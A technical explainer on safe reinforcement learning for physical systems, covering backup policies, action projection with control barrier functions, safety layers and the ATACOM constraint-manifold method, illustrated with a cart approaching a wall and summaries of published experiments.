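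If the agent stores the action it proposed instead of the one the backup took, its records will pair accelerating at 9.22 m with the cart moving to 9.44 m and slowing to 2.0 m/s. After enough such records, the agent learns that accelerating towards a wall is harmless, which is true only while the backup is there. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, Recovery RL, a 2021 method with separate task and recovery policies, treats interventions as part of the environment in this way. They warn that if the check wrongly lets some unsafe actions through early in training, the agent can get stuck proposing them because they earned a high reward.

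If the algorithm stores the executed action, the data correctly show that braking slowed the cart. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, can use such data whichever policy chose the action. Policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly, assume that the policy they are adjusting chose the actions, which is false when an override occurs.

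Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019), in *The Actor-Advisor*, tested a backup policy on a simulated robot that had to dock at a charging station on a table without falling off. The backup policy made the robot turn whenever it was facing an edge and too close to it, and a second rule turned it the right way near the charger. Their method multiplies the agent's probability for each action by the action's probability under these rules, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The agent uses the combined probabilities both to act and to learn. The robot learned better this way than when the same rules overrode its actions and the learning algorithm did not account for them.

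When the backup allows only one action, the combined probability of that action is 1 regardless of the network's output. Changing the network's parameters doesn't change this probability, so the gradient at that step is zero. Plisnier and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a backup that covers much of the table cannot distort learning elsewhere. But the robot also learns nothing from these steps about how to behave at the edge. If someone removed the backup, the robot's behaviour there would depend on how the network generalised from the rest of the table.

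A penalty gives the agent a reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, but only if the agent has an alternative. One version of SAILR on the half-cheetah used a simple heuristic that predicted the height of the body part one step ahead. The robot never violated the constraint while training with this heuristic, but the trained policy was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think this is probably because the heuristic rejected every action in some states. An agent that cannot avoid the penalty in such a state may still go there for the reward it collects on the way. Versions that planned several steps ahead produced policies that were also safe on their own.

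Training without safety violations is therefore no evidence that the agent has learned to be safe. This matters less if the backup stays in place after training, which is the simplest solution where possible. Some backups use planning that is too slow or computationally demanding to run on the finished machine. The policy then has to be tested without the backup before anyone relies on it.

### Learning the backup too

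Unlike a cart, which can simply brake, a robot in mid-stride has no obvious backup. The designer can instead train a second policy to stay safe, without regard to the task. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023) do this with ordinary reinforcement learning in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They assign a cost to unsafe states and train the backup to minimise the expected future cost. They treat states where this expected cost is low as the safe region, and a filter changes the agent's actions as little as possible to keep the system there.

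The method needs a probability distribution over the possible dynamics, such as one from a Gaussian process. The proof also requires that some policy can bring the cost down quickly enough, but nobody has to know that policy. The guarantee applies to each step, so it weakens over time. If the system stays in the safe region with probability 0.999 at each step, the guaranteed probability that it stays there for 1,000 steps is about 37%.

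Goodall and Belardinelli's method, RECREG, trains the task policy and the backup policy together. At step t, it accepts an action if the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is below a budget εₜ, assuming the backup acts from then on. The budgets must add up to at most ε, the total risk the designer will tolerate. For a run of 100 steps and a total of 0.05, equal budgets would be 0.0005 each. As the backup improves, RECREG accepts more actions, until the agent has the largest set of actions that the budget allows. Rejected actions get a value of zero in the task policy's table. The theory assumes that rewards are never negative, so a safe action can't have a lower value than a rejected one.

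Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the total risk stays within ε if the backup's own risk from the starting states is below ε and the check is correct. Their proof adds up the risks of the accepted actions but leaves out the risk from any backup actions before the first accepted one. That risk alone can be close to ε, so including it raises the limit to 2ε.

RECREG can make the check in three ways. The exact version knows the probabilities of all transitions and can compute a backup before training, so it is protected from the first episode. The model-based version estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and the model-free version learns the risk of each action directly. On a small Pac-Man game with a required safety probability of 0.99, the results at the end of training were:

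| Method | Transition probabilities | Safety probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without constraints | unknown | 0.396 | 0.989 |
| RECREG, model-free | unknown | 0.894 | 0.912 |
| RECREG, model-based | estimated | 0.984 | 0.063 |
| RECREG, exact | known | 0.997 | 0.995 |

With known dynamics, the agent was safe with no loss of return. Without known dynamics, it either fell far short of the safety target or came close to it but received almost no reward. The learning versions did better on easier problems. On a bridge-crossing task with a safety target of 0.95, the model-free version reached a safety probability of 0.998 and nearly the full return, while CPO and two Lagrangian methods received no reward.

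These scores cover only the last 100 episodes of training. Early in training, the learning versions have an untrained backup and an unreliable check, so both conditions of the proof may fail and violations can occur. The guarantee for the model-based version applies only after the agent has visited every combination of state and action many times, including dangerous ones. The required number of visits grows with the number of states and with (H/ε′)², where H is the number of steps ahead that the check covers and ε′ is the allowed error. For 100 states, H = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, these factors alone give 100 million visits per combination.

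Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version for images, which simulates 512 possible futures in a learned model before each action. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG cut the violation rate from 17.9 to 2.5 per 10,000 and achieved a slightly higher return than the unconstrained learner. In a Safety Gym navigation task, the violation rate fell from 5.6% to 0.5% and the return fell from 22.2 to 17.3. These runs used a fixed budget of 0.01 per step. Over Safety Gym's 1,000-step episodes the budgets add up to 10, so the proof gives no safety guarantee, and the only evidence for this version is experimental.

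An agent can learn its backup policy instead of being given one in advance, but it still needs one. Until the learned backup works, it can't prevent safety violations. A designer who can't tolerate these violations has to train the backup somewhere else first, such as in a simulator, or calculate it from a model, and both require prior knowledge.

Sometimes no ready-made backup is available. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, study vehicles that make manoeuvres to learn about their own dynamics. Their planner, which does not use reinforcement learning, accepts such a manoeuvre only after verifying it together with a backup for what follows. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan it verified. For a racing car with unknown tyre grip, the planner has no backup that is safe by construction, so it tests candidate plans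 against many sampled values of the grip, and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

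## What does it take to correct each action by optimisation?

At 9.22 m and 2.4 m/s, the accelerating cart only had to brake at about 2.9 m/s², but its backup braked at 4 m/s². Action projection makes the smaller correction. When the agent proposes an action a, a solver looks for the safe action b that lies closest to it:

minimise ½‖b − a‖² over all b in the safe action set of the current state.

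Here ‖b − a‖ is the ordinary distance between the two actions. A safe proposal is its own nearest safe action, so the correction does not change it.

When the velocity-controlled cart is at 9.95 m, speeds up to 0.5 m/s are safe. The correction leaves a proposed speed of 0.3 m/s unchanged and reduces proposals of 0.8 and 1.0 m/s to 0.5 m/s.

The nearest safe action also has to be unique. If a robot heading straight for a pillar can pass on either side, its safe steering angles form two separate ranges that are equally close to straight ahead. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, rule out such ties by assuming that the safe action set is convex, meaning that it contains every action between any two of its members. They call the assumption mild because designers commonly replace a complicated safe action set with a convex one inside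 it, which for the robot would mean giving up one side of the pillar.

### From a barrier to a quadratic programme

The solver needs a description of the safe action set that it can compute with. Control barrier functions (CBFs) supply one for control-affine systems, whose rate of change is linear in the action:

ds/dt = f(s) + G(s)a.

The term f(s) describes how the state drifts when the action is zero, and G(s) describes how strongly the action affects it. Let h(s) be a function that is zero or positive exactly in the states where the system should stay. For the velocity-controlled cart, h(s) can be the distance to the wall, 10 − x.

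*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the theory to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a system stays in such a set exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0, provided the gradient of h is not zero there. But a controller that enforces this condition only at the boundary can approach it at full speed and then has to change its action instantly. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) warns that such a controller may be discontinuous and sensitive to noise. Requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere would avoid the jump, but then the cart could never move closer to the wall.

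The CBF condition is a compromise:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(s)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = κh with a positive constant κ. In that case h can shrink no faster than h(0)e^(−κt), which never reaches zero. Far from the boundary the condition leaves plenty of freedom, and at the boundary it turns into Nagumo's.

By the chain rule, dh/dt = ∇h(s)·(f(s) + G(s)a), where ∇h is the gradient of h. In any given state, everything in this expression except a is a known number, so the condition is a linear inequality in the action. Projection then takes the form

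minimise ½‖b − a‖² subject to ∇h(s)·(f(s) + G(s)b) ≥ −κh(s).

This problem has a quadratic objective and a linear constraint, so it is a quadratic programme (QP). *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) also combined barriers with Lyapunov functions in one QP, so that a controller could work towards a goal while satisfying a safety constraint.

For the velocity-controlled cart, the condition is v ≤ κ(10 − x). At 9.95 m, κ = 10 per second gives a limit of 0.5 m/s. A more cautious κ = 2 gives 0.1 m/s, and the cart has to start slowing down half a metre from the wall. With κ = 20 the limit is 1 m/s, and the cart hits the wall if it holds that speed for 0.1 s. The theory assumes that the action can change continuously, but a real machine updates it at intervals, so the designer has to account for the time between updates when choosing α.

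A function h is a CBF only if every state in the set has at least one available action that satisfies the condition. The main theorem, as stated by Ames and colleagues, is that a controller keeps the system in the set if it satisfies this condition and is Lipschitz continuous (its action doesn't change too abruptly with the state). If noise pushes the system out, h becomes negative, and the same condition forces it to rise again. The condition is also no stricter than necessary when the set is closed and bounded, because h is then a CBF for some α whenever some controller can keep the system inside.

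For the accelerating cart, h = 10 − x won't do as it stands, because dh/dt = −v doesn't contain the acceleration and leaves the solver nothing to choose. Including the stopping distance, h = 10 − x − v²/8, solves this. While the cart moves towards the wall, the condition works out as

a ≤ −4 + 4κh/v.

At h = 0 the cart has to brake fully, and with more room it may brake less or accelerate. Full braking always satisfies the inequality, so this programme always has a solution.

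### A correction in three lines of code

QPs usually call for an iterative solver, but with a single linear constraint there is a formula for the answer. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, used it to add a "safety layer" to a policy network. They describe safety by signals, such as the temperature in a data centre, each with an upper limit C. A small neural network takes the state and outputs coefficients g(s) that predict a signal c one step ahead:

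next c ≈ c + g(s)·a.

The layer then computes

λ = max(0, (c + g·a − C) / (g·g))

and executes a − λg. If the predicted signal is within its limit, λ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the correction moves the action by the shortest route to where the prediction equals the limit. For the cart at 9.95 m, c = 9.95, C = 10 and g = 0.1, since the cart holds its speed for 0.1 s. A proposal of 0.8 m/s gives λ = 0.03/0.01 = 3, and the executed speed is 0.8 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.5 m/s.

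With several constraints, the layer computes a λ for each and corrects only for the constraint with the largest λ. This correction is exact if at most one constraint is active at the solution. Dalal and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable for avoiding obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is closest, and they observed no problems near corners.

They tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship. With the layer, the agent committed no violations in any of the ten runs per task. When they instead subtracted a penalty from the reward near the boundaries, many violations remained at all six margin widths they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach its target.

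However, a one-step prediction doesn't account for stopping distances. Dalal and colleagues left room for inertia by moving the limits inwards, for example by 0.05 on each side of a corridor of width 1. That was enough for their spaceship, but a faster one would need more room, and the method doesn't calculate how much. The layer also needs training data, which came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each ending early if it broke a constraint. For real systems, Dalal and colleagues suggest setting conservative limits and letting a cautious controller take over whenever the system crosses one. So although the safety layer needs no iterative solver, it would still rely on a backup policy on a real machine.

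Predictive safety filters plan further ahead. At each step, the solver searches for a first action close to the agent's and a continuation that satisfies the constraints under every disturbance the designer considers possible. The system executes the first action, and the filter plans again. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) describes a version in which the solver also chooses the continuation, whereas model predictive shielding simulates a fixed backup. Choosing the continuation can permit more actions, but the optimisation has to cover many future steps. A plan of finite length must also end in a safe state, such as a standstill.

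### Two proposals, one action

The filter changes both 0.8 and 1.0 m/s to 0.5 m/s, so they lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. If the cart could also move sideways, the filter would keep the sideways part of each proposal and discard the excess towards the wall. In a corner, where two constraints meet, the filter maps all proposals in a wedge-shaped region to a single action.

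Correcting each action by optimisation can stall learning. Many algorithms for continuous actions train an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates the return that follows each action. A deterministic actor outputs one action per state, and the algorithm adjusts this output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

Suppose the cart's goal is at 9.97 m, so from 9.95 m the best speed is 0.2 m/s. The actor currently outputs 0.8, the filter reduces this to 0.5, and the cart overshoots. The algorithm ought to lower the output, but what it does depends on where the filter sits:

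- **In the environment.** The critic learns the value of the proposed speed. All speeds from 0.5 to 1 have the same value, so an accurate critic is flat there and gives no direction.
- **In the policy.** The critic learns the value of the executed speed and can rate 0.2 above 0.5. But the executed speed is the smaller of a and 0.5, which has a slope of zero for any a above 0.5. The chain rule multiplies the critic's slope by that zero.

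Markgraf and colleagues call the first effect a flat-lining critic. The second is the zero-gradient problem, which *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) attributes to the tight coupling between the policy update and the projection. Its method finds a better action within the safe set and trains the actor to output that action, so it never needs the projection's gradient. According to *FlowPG* (2024), which replaces projection with a learned generative mapping, the zero-gradient problem is worst early in training.

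### The filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, March 2026) compare the two placements in theory and in experiments. They first prove that the best achievable return is the same for both. In both placements, each step runs from the state to a proposed action, then to the executed action and the next state. Only the boundary between policy and environment differs. A policy that is safe by itself can propose its actions to the filter, which leaves them unchanged.

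For some algorithms, even the learning is identical under both placements of the filter. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) uses a randomised policy and a critic that values states rather than actions. It raises the probability of proposals that led to better results than the critic predicted. The proposals, results and state values don't depend on where the filter is placed, so both placements produce exactly the same updates from the same starting point.

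For deterministic actors, however, Markgraf and colleagues expected aliasing to do more harm with the filter in the policy. The slope of the projection is exactly zero, whereas errors in a learned critic may leave some slope for the actor to follow.

When the filter is in the environment, the usual fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.09 for proposing 0.8 m/s and 0.25 for proposing 1.0 m/s, so the critic's slope now points back towards 0.5 m/s. A reward penalty doesn't help when the filter is in the policy, because its effect on the actor still has to pass through the filter's zero slope. The algorithm can instead add the squared distance directly to the actor's loss, but this pulls the proposal only to the edge of the safe range, not inside it, and doesn't account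 for later steps. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, the penalty critic, which estimates the total of future penalties after each proposal. Its slope reaches the actor without passing through the filter, and in their illustrations the policy moved into the interior of the safe set.

They tested this with TD3, which has a deterministic actor, and with A2C. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point mass past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. Each setting had seven training runs. The table gives the mean returns for TD3, where closer to zero is better. For each repair, it shows the best result among the weights 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

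| Task | Environment, no repair | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no repair | Policy, distance in loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without repairs, placing the filter in the environment worked better than placing it in the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the results were close. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged. Both repairs for the policy placement helped on all four tasks, and in statistical tests at least one of them always matched or beat the environment placement with a penalty. Of the two repairs, the penalty critic did better where staying safe also helps with the task, as in balancing. Adding the distance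 to the loss did better on the obstacle course, where the best safe action usually lies on the boundary.

These differences are somewhat uncertain because returns on the obstacle course had a standard deviation of about 20, and picking the best of four weights favours the repaired versions. The reward penalty also lowered the return on the pendulum and building tasks at every weight. On the building task, a weight of 1 cut the filter's interventions from about 17 per test run to none, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1.

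With A2C, the unrepaired placements gave identical results, as predicted. On the pendulum, a reward penalty with w = 0.5 improved the mean return from −177 to −25, but w = 2 improved it only to −156. On the obstacle course, every repair made the results worse. At w = 2, the reward penalty lowered the return from −19.5 to −56.1, and the filter intervened more often.

Fixed penalties are at least as hard to tune. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) subtracted a constant from the reward each time a failsafe controller had to step in. A penalty of 0.01 did not change how often this happened, while with 0.1 the agent learned to avoid interventions above all else. Markgraf and colleagues say penalties proportional to the correction have worked better, and cite experiments on a real quadrotor. But any penalty changes the problem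 the agent is solving, and a large one can keep the agent away from the boundary even when the best safe action is there.

### The nearest action and the best one

Projection picks the safe action nearest to the proposed one, which may not be the best safe action. Gros and colleagues show how this can go wrong in Q-learning, where the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the cart has correctly learned a value of 3 for 0.2 m/s and 1 for 0.5 m/s. It has never gone faster here, so it extrapolates its estimates for higher speeds and gets 4 for 1.0 m/s. The agent proposes 1.0 m/s, and the filter executes 0.5 m/s, the nearest safe speed, even though 0.2 m/s has a higher value.

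The remedy is to pick the highest-valued action directly from the safe set. Gros and colleagues prove that this gives the optimal safe policy if the value estimates are correct for all safe actions. However, maximising a neural network's output under constraints is generally much harder than solving a quadratic programme.

For deterministic actors, they show that the policy gradient has to include the slope of the projection, and that leaving it out generally biases learning. With linear constraints, including it keeps only the part of the update that runs parallel to the active constraints. The zero gradient is therefore correct in that changing the proposal from 0.8 to 0.79 makes no difference to the cart, but it doesn't indicate that a bigger change would help.

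Randomised policies can avoid this problem. Gros and colleagues prove that the policy gradient is unbiased if the algorithm combines the probability of the proposed action with the advantage of the executed one. If the proposals are spread widely enough, some fall below 0.5 m/s, and the algorithm learns from their results which way to adjust the policy.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that filtering need not reduce final performance. The paper keeps the filter in the environment during both training and use, and assumes that it is perfect, meaning that it changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest control invariant set within the safe set. The paper proves that if a policy is within ε of the optimum in the filtered environment, the policy and its filter together are within ε of the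 best safe policy. This is compatible with the Q-learning example because the agent now learns the value of each proposal after filtering. Proposing 1.0 m/s has the same value as proposing 0.5 m/s, so the agent prefers 0.2 m/s.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. One filter used model predictive shielding, with a learned backup policy that had to bring the car safely to a stop. It allowed no violations in five runs per task, and the final returns matched or exceeded those of CPO and an unfiltered learner. The filters they tested replaced unsafe actions instead of projecting them, but the theorem covers both methods. The theorem is a good answer to the objection that filters limit what an agent can eventually achieve, but it doesn't cover how long learning takes, and aliasing slows learning. The perfect filter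 is also hard to obtain. Oh and colleagues had to approximate it with neural networks because the exact computation doesn't scale beyond six state dimensions.

### Solver time and derivatives

The filter has to solve an optimisation problem before every action. Ames and colleagues note that with a single barrier and no limits on the action, this problem has a closed-form solution, so the filter needs only a few multiplications. With several constraints or motor limits, it generally needs an iterative solver, and the solving time depends on how complicated the safe action set is (a measured comparison with ATACOM comes later).

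A filter inside the policy slows training because the algorithm has to differentiate through the solver. The executed action satisfies a set of equations called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, and differentiating them shows how that action changes with the proposed one. In the experiments of Markgraf and colleagues, 10,000 training steps of TD3 with the filter inside the policy took 3.6 times as long as with the filter in the environment on the obstacle course, and about 12 times as long on the quadrotor and building tasks. They expect better differentiable solvers to narrow the gap, and mention that designers can often split a large problem into parts and solve them in parallel. The easiest way to avoid the slowdown is to leave the filter in the environment, which needs no derivatives and was a strong baseline in their tests.

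### When no action satisfies the constraints

A programme can also turn out to have no solution, often because the barrier ignores the limits of the machine. For constraints that the action affects only indirectly, Ames and colleagues describe a standard construction that applies a barrier condition twice. With a rate of 2 per second both times, it requires the accelerating cart to satisfy

a ≤ 4(10 − x) − 4v.

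At 8 m and 4 m/s, this requires braking at 8 m/s², twice the brakes' maximum. The solver finds no solution, although full braking would still stop the cart just at the wall.

Ames and colleagues build the barrier from an evading manoeuvre, such as swerving or braking hard. For each state, the designer works out the path the system would follow if it carried out the manoeuvre from there, and sets h(s) to the smallest safety margin along that path. For full braking, this gives 10 − x − v²/8, the barrier that worked earlier. Under mild conditions, the manoeuvre satisfies the CBF condition wherever h ≥ 0, so the programme always has a solution there, and the solver can choose a gentler action.

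This is a good solution for a cart, but it effectively brings back a backup policy. Someone has to know a manoeuvre, even if it never takes control, and a poor one makes the permitted set small. If h has no formula, the designer has to approximate it and its gradient by simulation, which takes a lot of computation for systems with many state variables.

Besides feasibility, the safety theorem assumes that the controller's action doesn't jump as the state changes. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for this continuity: every state in the set must have an action that satisfies all the constraints with some room to spare. The cart doesn't meet this condition at the edge of its set, where only full braking is allowed. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) includes this spare room in the definition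 of a CBF. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a somewhat larger set than the intended one, so a designer can choose the intended set with a margin.

Thumm and colleagues had to handle failed projections in practice. Their method moves a robot's target to a nearby point and checks that the path there avoids everywhere the obstacles could reach. If the method can't find a path it can verify, the robot executes a neutral action, such as zero, and a failsafe controller can stop it if necessary.

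## How can the geometry of the constraints make every action safe?

Near a limit, a projection filter turns many different proposals into the same action, which can leave the agent with nothing to learn from. ATACOM, short for Acting on the TAngent Space of the COnstraint Manifold, rescales the proposals instead. For the velocity-controlled cart, it multiplies the requested speed by a factor that is almost 1 far from the wall and falls towards zero as the cart gets closer. With the simplest settings, at 0.1 m from the wall, it reduces a request for 1 m/s to 0.10 m/s and a request for 0.5 m/s to 0.05 m/s, so both speeds are safe but still different.

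Liu and colleagues derive this factor from the constraints and a model of the machine. The same derivation works for a robot arm with many constraints, but for the cart, each step is one line of arithmetic.

### From an inequality to a surface

The starting point is a constraint k(s) ≤ 0. ATACOM adds a slack variable μ, which cannot be negative, and turns the inequality into an equation:

k(s) + μ = 0.

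For the cart, k(s) = x − 10, so the slack μ = 10 − x is the distance d to the wall.

If we plot the cart's position against its slack, the pairs that satisfy the equation form a straight line that ends at the wall, where the slack is zero. Every point on the line corresponds to a safe position. A system with several constraints has one slack variable for each, and the combinations of state and slack that satisfy all the equations form a smooth surface in a higher-dimensional space. This surface is called the constraint manifold. A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, as the Earth does to someone standing on it.

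The tangent space at a point on the surface contains all the velocities the point can have while moving along the surface. The cart's line has only one tangent direction, along which the cart loses a metre of slack for every metre it moves towards the wall. A system that always moves along its surface satisfies its constraints as long as the slack stays above zero. The cart could still slide off the end of the line at full speed, so something has to slow it down.

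### Making the slack run out ever more slowly

ATACOM slows it down by giving the slack its own equation of motion:

dμ/dt = α(μ)w.

Here w is a virtual control input, which exists only in the calculation, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(μ) = βμ with a positive constant β. The smaller the slack, the less effect w has on it. With β = 1 and w never below −1, the slack can shrink no faster than μ(0)e^(−t), so it never reaches zero. This is the barrier condition of the previous section, with the slack in place of h.

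The system stays on the surface if k(s) + μ does not change. For the cart, k changes at the rate v and, with β = 1, the slack changes at the rate d·w, so the condition is

v + d·w = 0.

This is one equation with two unknowns, so its solutions lie along a line. The solution of length 1 with a positive speed is v = d/√(1 + d²) and w = −1/√(1 + d²). ATACOM multiplies this solution by the agent's action a, so the cart's speed is

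v = a·d/√(1 + d²).

A request for 1 m/s becomes 0.98 m/s at 5 m from the wall, 0.71 m/s at 1 m and 0.10 m/s at 0.1 m. For any request between −1 and 1, w also stays between −1 and 1, so the bound on the slack applies. An agent that always requests full speed slows down as it approaches the wall and never reaches it.

When a robot beside the same wall can move in two dimensions, the factor d/√(1 + d²) scales only the part of its action that points towards or away from the wall. The part along the wall is unchanged, so the robot can drive along the wall at full speed, however close it is.

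### Drift, contraction and the agent's own action

Most machines also move when they receive no command. Let b be the command that the machine executes, so that ds/dt = f(s) + G(s)b, as for control barrier functions. The constraints then change at the rate ψ + J_k G b, where J_k is the matrix of their partial derivatives and ψ = J_k f is the part caused by the drift. Put J_k G next to a diagonal matrix A containing the values of α(μ), and call the combined matrix J. The condition for staying on the surface becomes

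ψ + J(b, w) = 0.

ATACOM's controller is

(b, w) = −J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + Ba.

J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J, which gives the smallest solution when there are more unknowns than equations. The value c = k(s) + μ measures how far the system is from the surface, and λ is a positive constant. The columns of B are directions that leave k + μ unchanged, so JB = 0.

The first term compensates for drift. Suppose the cart stands on a conveyor belt that carries it towards the wall at 0.2 m/s, and the agent requests zero. With β = 1, the first term adds a velocity of −0.2/(1 + d²). At 5 m this is less than 0.01 m/s in magnitude, so the belt carries the cart almost freely and the slack shrinks. At 0.1 m it is −0.198 m/s, which cancels nearly all of the belt's motion.

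If the belt runs away from the wall, the same formula drives the cart towards the wall to cancel a motion that was making the cart safer. Liu and colleagues prevent this with drift clipping, which replaces negative entries of ψ with zero. They illustrate it with a robot in the path of a moving obstacle, whose motion also enters ψ. Once the obstacle has passed, a robot with clipping soon returns to its original direction instead of following the obstacle.

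The second term, called the contraction term, only matters when there is an error to correct. If a disturbance pushes the cart 2 cm past its limit, c is about 0.02, and with λ = 5 per second the term moves the cart back at 0.1 m/s. The third term turns the agent's action into a motion along the surface, as the factor does for the cart.

At each time step, the algorithm carries out these operations:

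1. It sets each slack to −k(s), or to a tiny positive tolerance if the constraint is at or past its limit.
2. It computes J and ψ from the model.
3. It computes the directions B.
4. It computes c, which is zero if every constraint holds with at least the tolerance to spare.
5. It applies the controller and sends b to the machine.

The algorithm recalculates the slack from the state each time, so the slack cannot drift from the true distance. The agent records its own action a with the resulting state and reward. To the agent, the mapping is therefore part of the environment, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it. The mapping has to stay in place after training, because the policy has learned to choose actions that only work with it.

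Some tasks also have equations to satisfy, such as one that keeps a tool on a surface. These equations become extra rows of J with no slack. The machine's controls must then be able to independently change the quantity each equation constrains, everywhere the method operates.

### An action that keeps its meaning

The directions in B are not unique. For the cart, both (d, −1)/√(1 + d²) and its opposite have length 1 and satisfy the equation. Either is safe, but with the second, an action of +1 moves the cart away from the wall. Standard matrix decompositions can switch between such choices from one state to the next. An action of +1 might then move the cart forwards at 9.4 m and backwards at 9.5 m, which makes learning very hard.

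Early versions of the method had a similar problem, but for a different reason: they used the equation k + ½μ² = 0, in which a positive and a negative value of the slack μ fit the same state. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, show that the tangent directions at these two values move the system in opposite directions. The agent does not observe the slack, so it cannot tell which way its action will move the system. The researchers replaced the square with functions that allow only one slack value per state, and built the tangent directions by projecting the machine's original actions onto the tangent space. They also extended the method to control-affine systems, which include wheeled robots that can drive and turn but cannot move sideways.

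The later formulation, with its equation of motion for the slack, takes any set of perpendicular directions from a standard decomposition as the columns of a matrix B. It then rotates or reflects them to match the original actions, represented by a matrix T, as closely as possible. The rotation or reflection Q that brings BQ closest to T has a Classic closed-form solution, Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of BᵀT. For the cart, Q is either 1 or −1, whichever makes +1 mean forwards.

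No way of choosing the directions works for every surface. If an equation confines the system to a sphere, for example, the hairy ball theorem rules out directions that vary smoothly everywhere. Liu and colleagues leave the choice of T for such cases to future work.

### Controlling acceleration

For the cart with an accelerator and brakes, x − 10 ≤ 0 fails as the constraint for the same reason that 10 − x failed as a barrier: its rate of change does not contain the acceleration. Liu and colleagues replace a constraint k(s) ≤ 0 on position with

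ζ(k(s)) + dk/dt ≤ 0,

where ζ is an increasing function with ζ(0) = 0. With ζ(k) = 2k, the cart must satisfy v ≤ 2(10 − x), so it may travel at 2 m/s at 9 m and at 0.2 m/s at 9.9 m. Acceleration changes this constraint directly, and the rest of the derivation works as before, with an additional term in the drift.

The conversion ignores how strong the brakes are, so at 8 m and 4 m/s it requires the same impossible braking as the double barrier condition. Using the stopping distance solves this problem here too. With x + v²/8 ≤ 10 as the constraint, the drift term requires braking at exactly 4 m/s² at the limit.

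### What the theorem assumes

The safety theorem of Liu and colleagues needs more than a list of constraints. Its assumptions are:

- **Dynamics.** The designer knows f and G exactly, and neither changes too abruptly with the state.
- **States.** The states of interest form a closed and bounded set that the system cannot leave.
- **Constraints.** Each constraint function has a continuous derivative, and at least one state satisfies all of them.
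- **Rank.** Wherever some constraints are at their limits, the rows of J_k G for those constraints are linearly independent.
- **Feasible control.** Throughout the region that the theorem covers, some command within the machine's limits satisfies ψ + J(b, w) = 0.

The rank condition means the controls can change each constraint at its limit independently of the others. A robot with two control inputs can therefore be at two limits at once but not three. Away from the limits, the slack entries in J satisfy the condition automatically.

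Sensible constraints can violate the rank condition. The rate of change of x + v²/8 is v + vb/4, so the acceleration b has no effect on it when the cart stands still. If the cart is standing still at the wall, J_k G is zero and the condition fails, so the theorem does not cover this state even though it is safe.

The proof uses V = ½‖c‖², which is zero on the surface and positive elsewhere. Under the controller, the drift cancels, the agent's action has no effect on c, and only the contraction term remains:

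dV/dt = −λcᵀJJ⁺c ≤ 0.

Where J has full rank, this makes c shrink in proportion to e^(−λt). *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits the theorem into two statements. The first is that a system that starts near enough to the surface approaches it over time, and the second is that a system that starts on the surface stays there. Safe exploration depends on the second statement, because a system that is still approaching the surface may violate its constraints on the way.

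"Near enough" excludes points where the contraction term gives no direction towards safety. Suppose a robot on a line must stay at least 1 m from the origin on either side, so that k(s) = 1 − s². At the origin, the safe regions on either side are equally close and the derivative of k is zero. If the agent also requests no movement, the robot stays at the origin.

The theorem covers controllers whose action varies continuously, but an exploring agent draws a new random action at every step. Liu and colleagues treat this as a system that switches between controllers. Every action makes V fall or stay the same, so the result still holds as long as the agent keeps each action for some minimum time. The mapping has to update continuously while the agent's action stays fixed. A computer updates it at intervals, and the proof doesn't cover the resulting error.

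Another result allows for errors in the model. Suppose an unknown disturbance changes the state at a rate of at most ω, and the norm of J_k is at most M. If the required control exists, the rank condition holds and

λ ≥ Mω/r,

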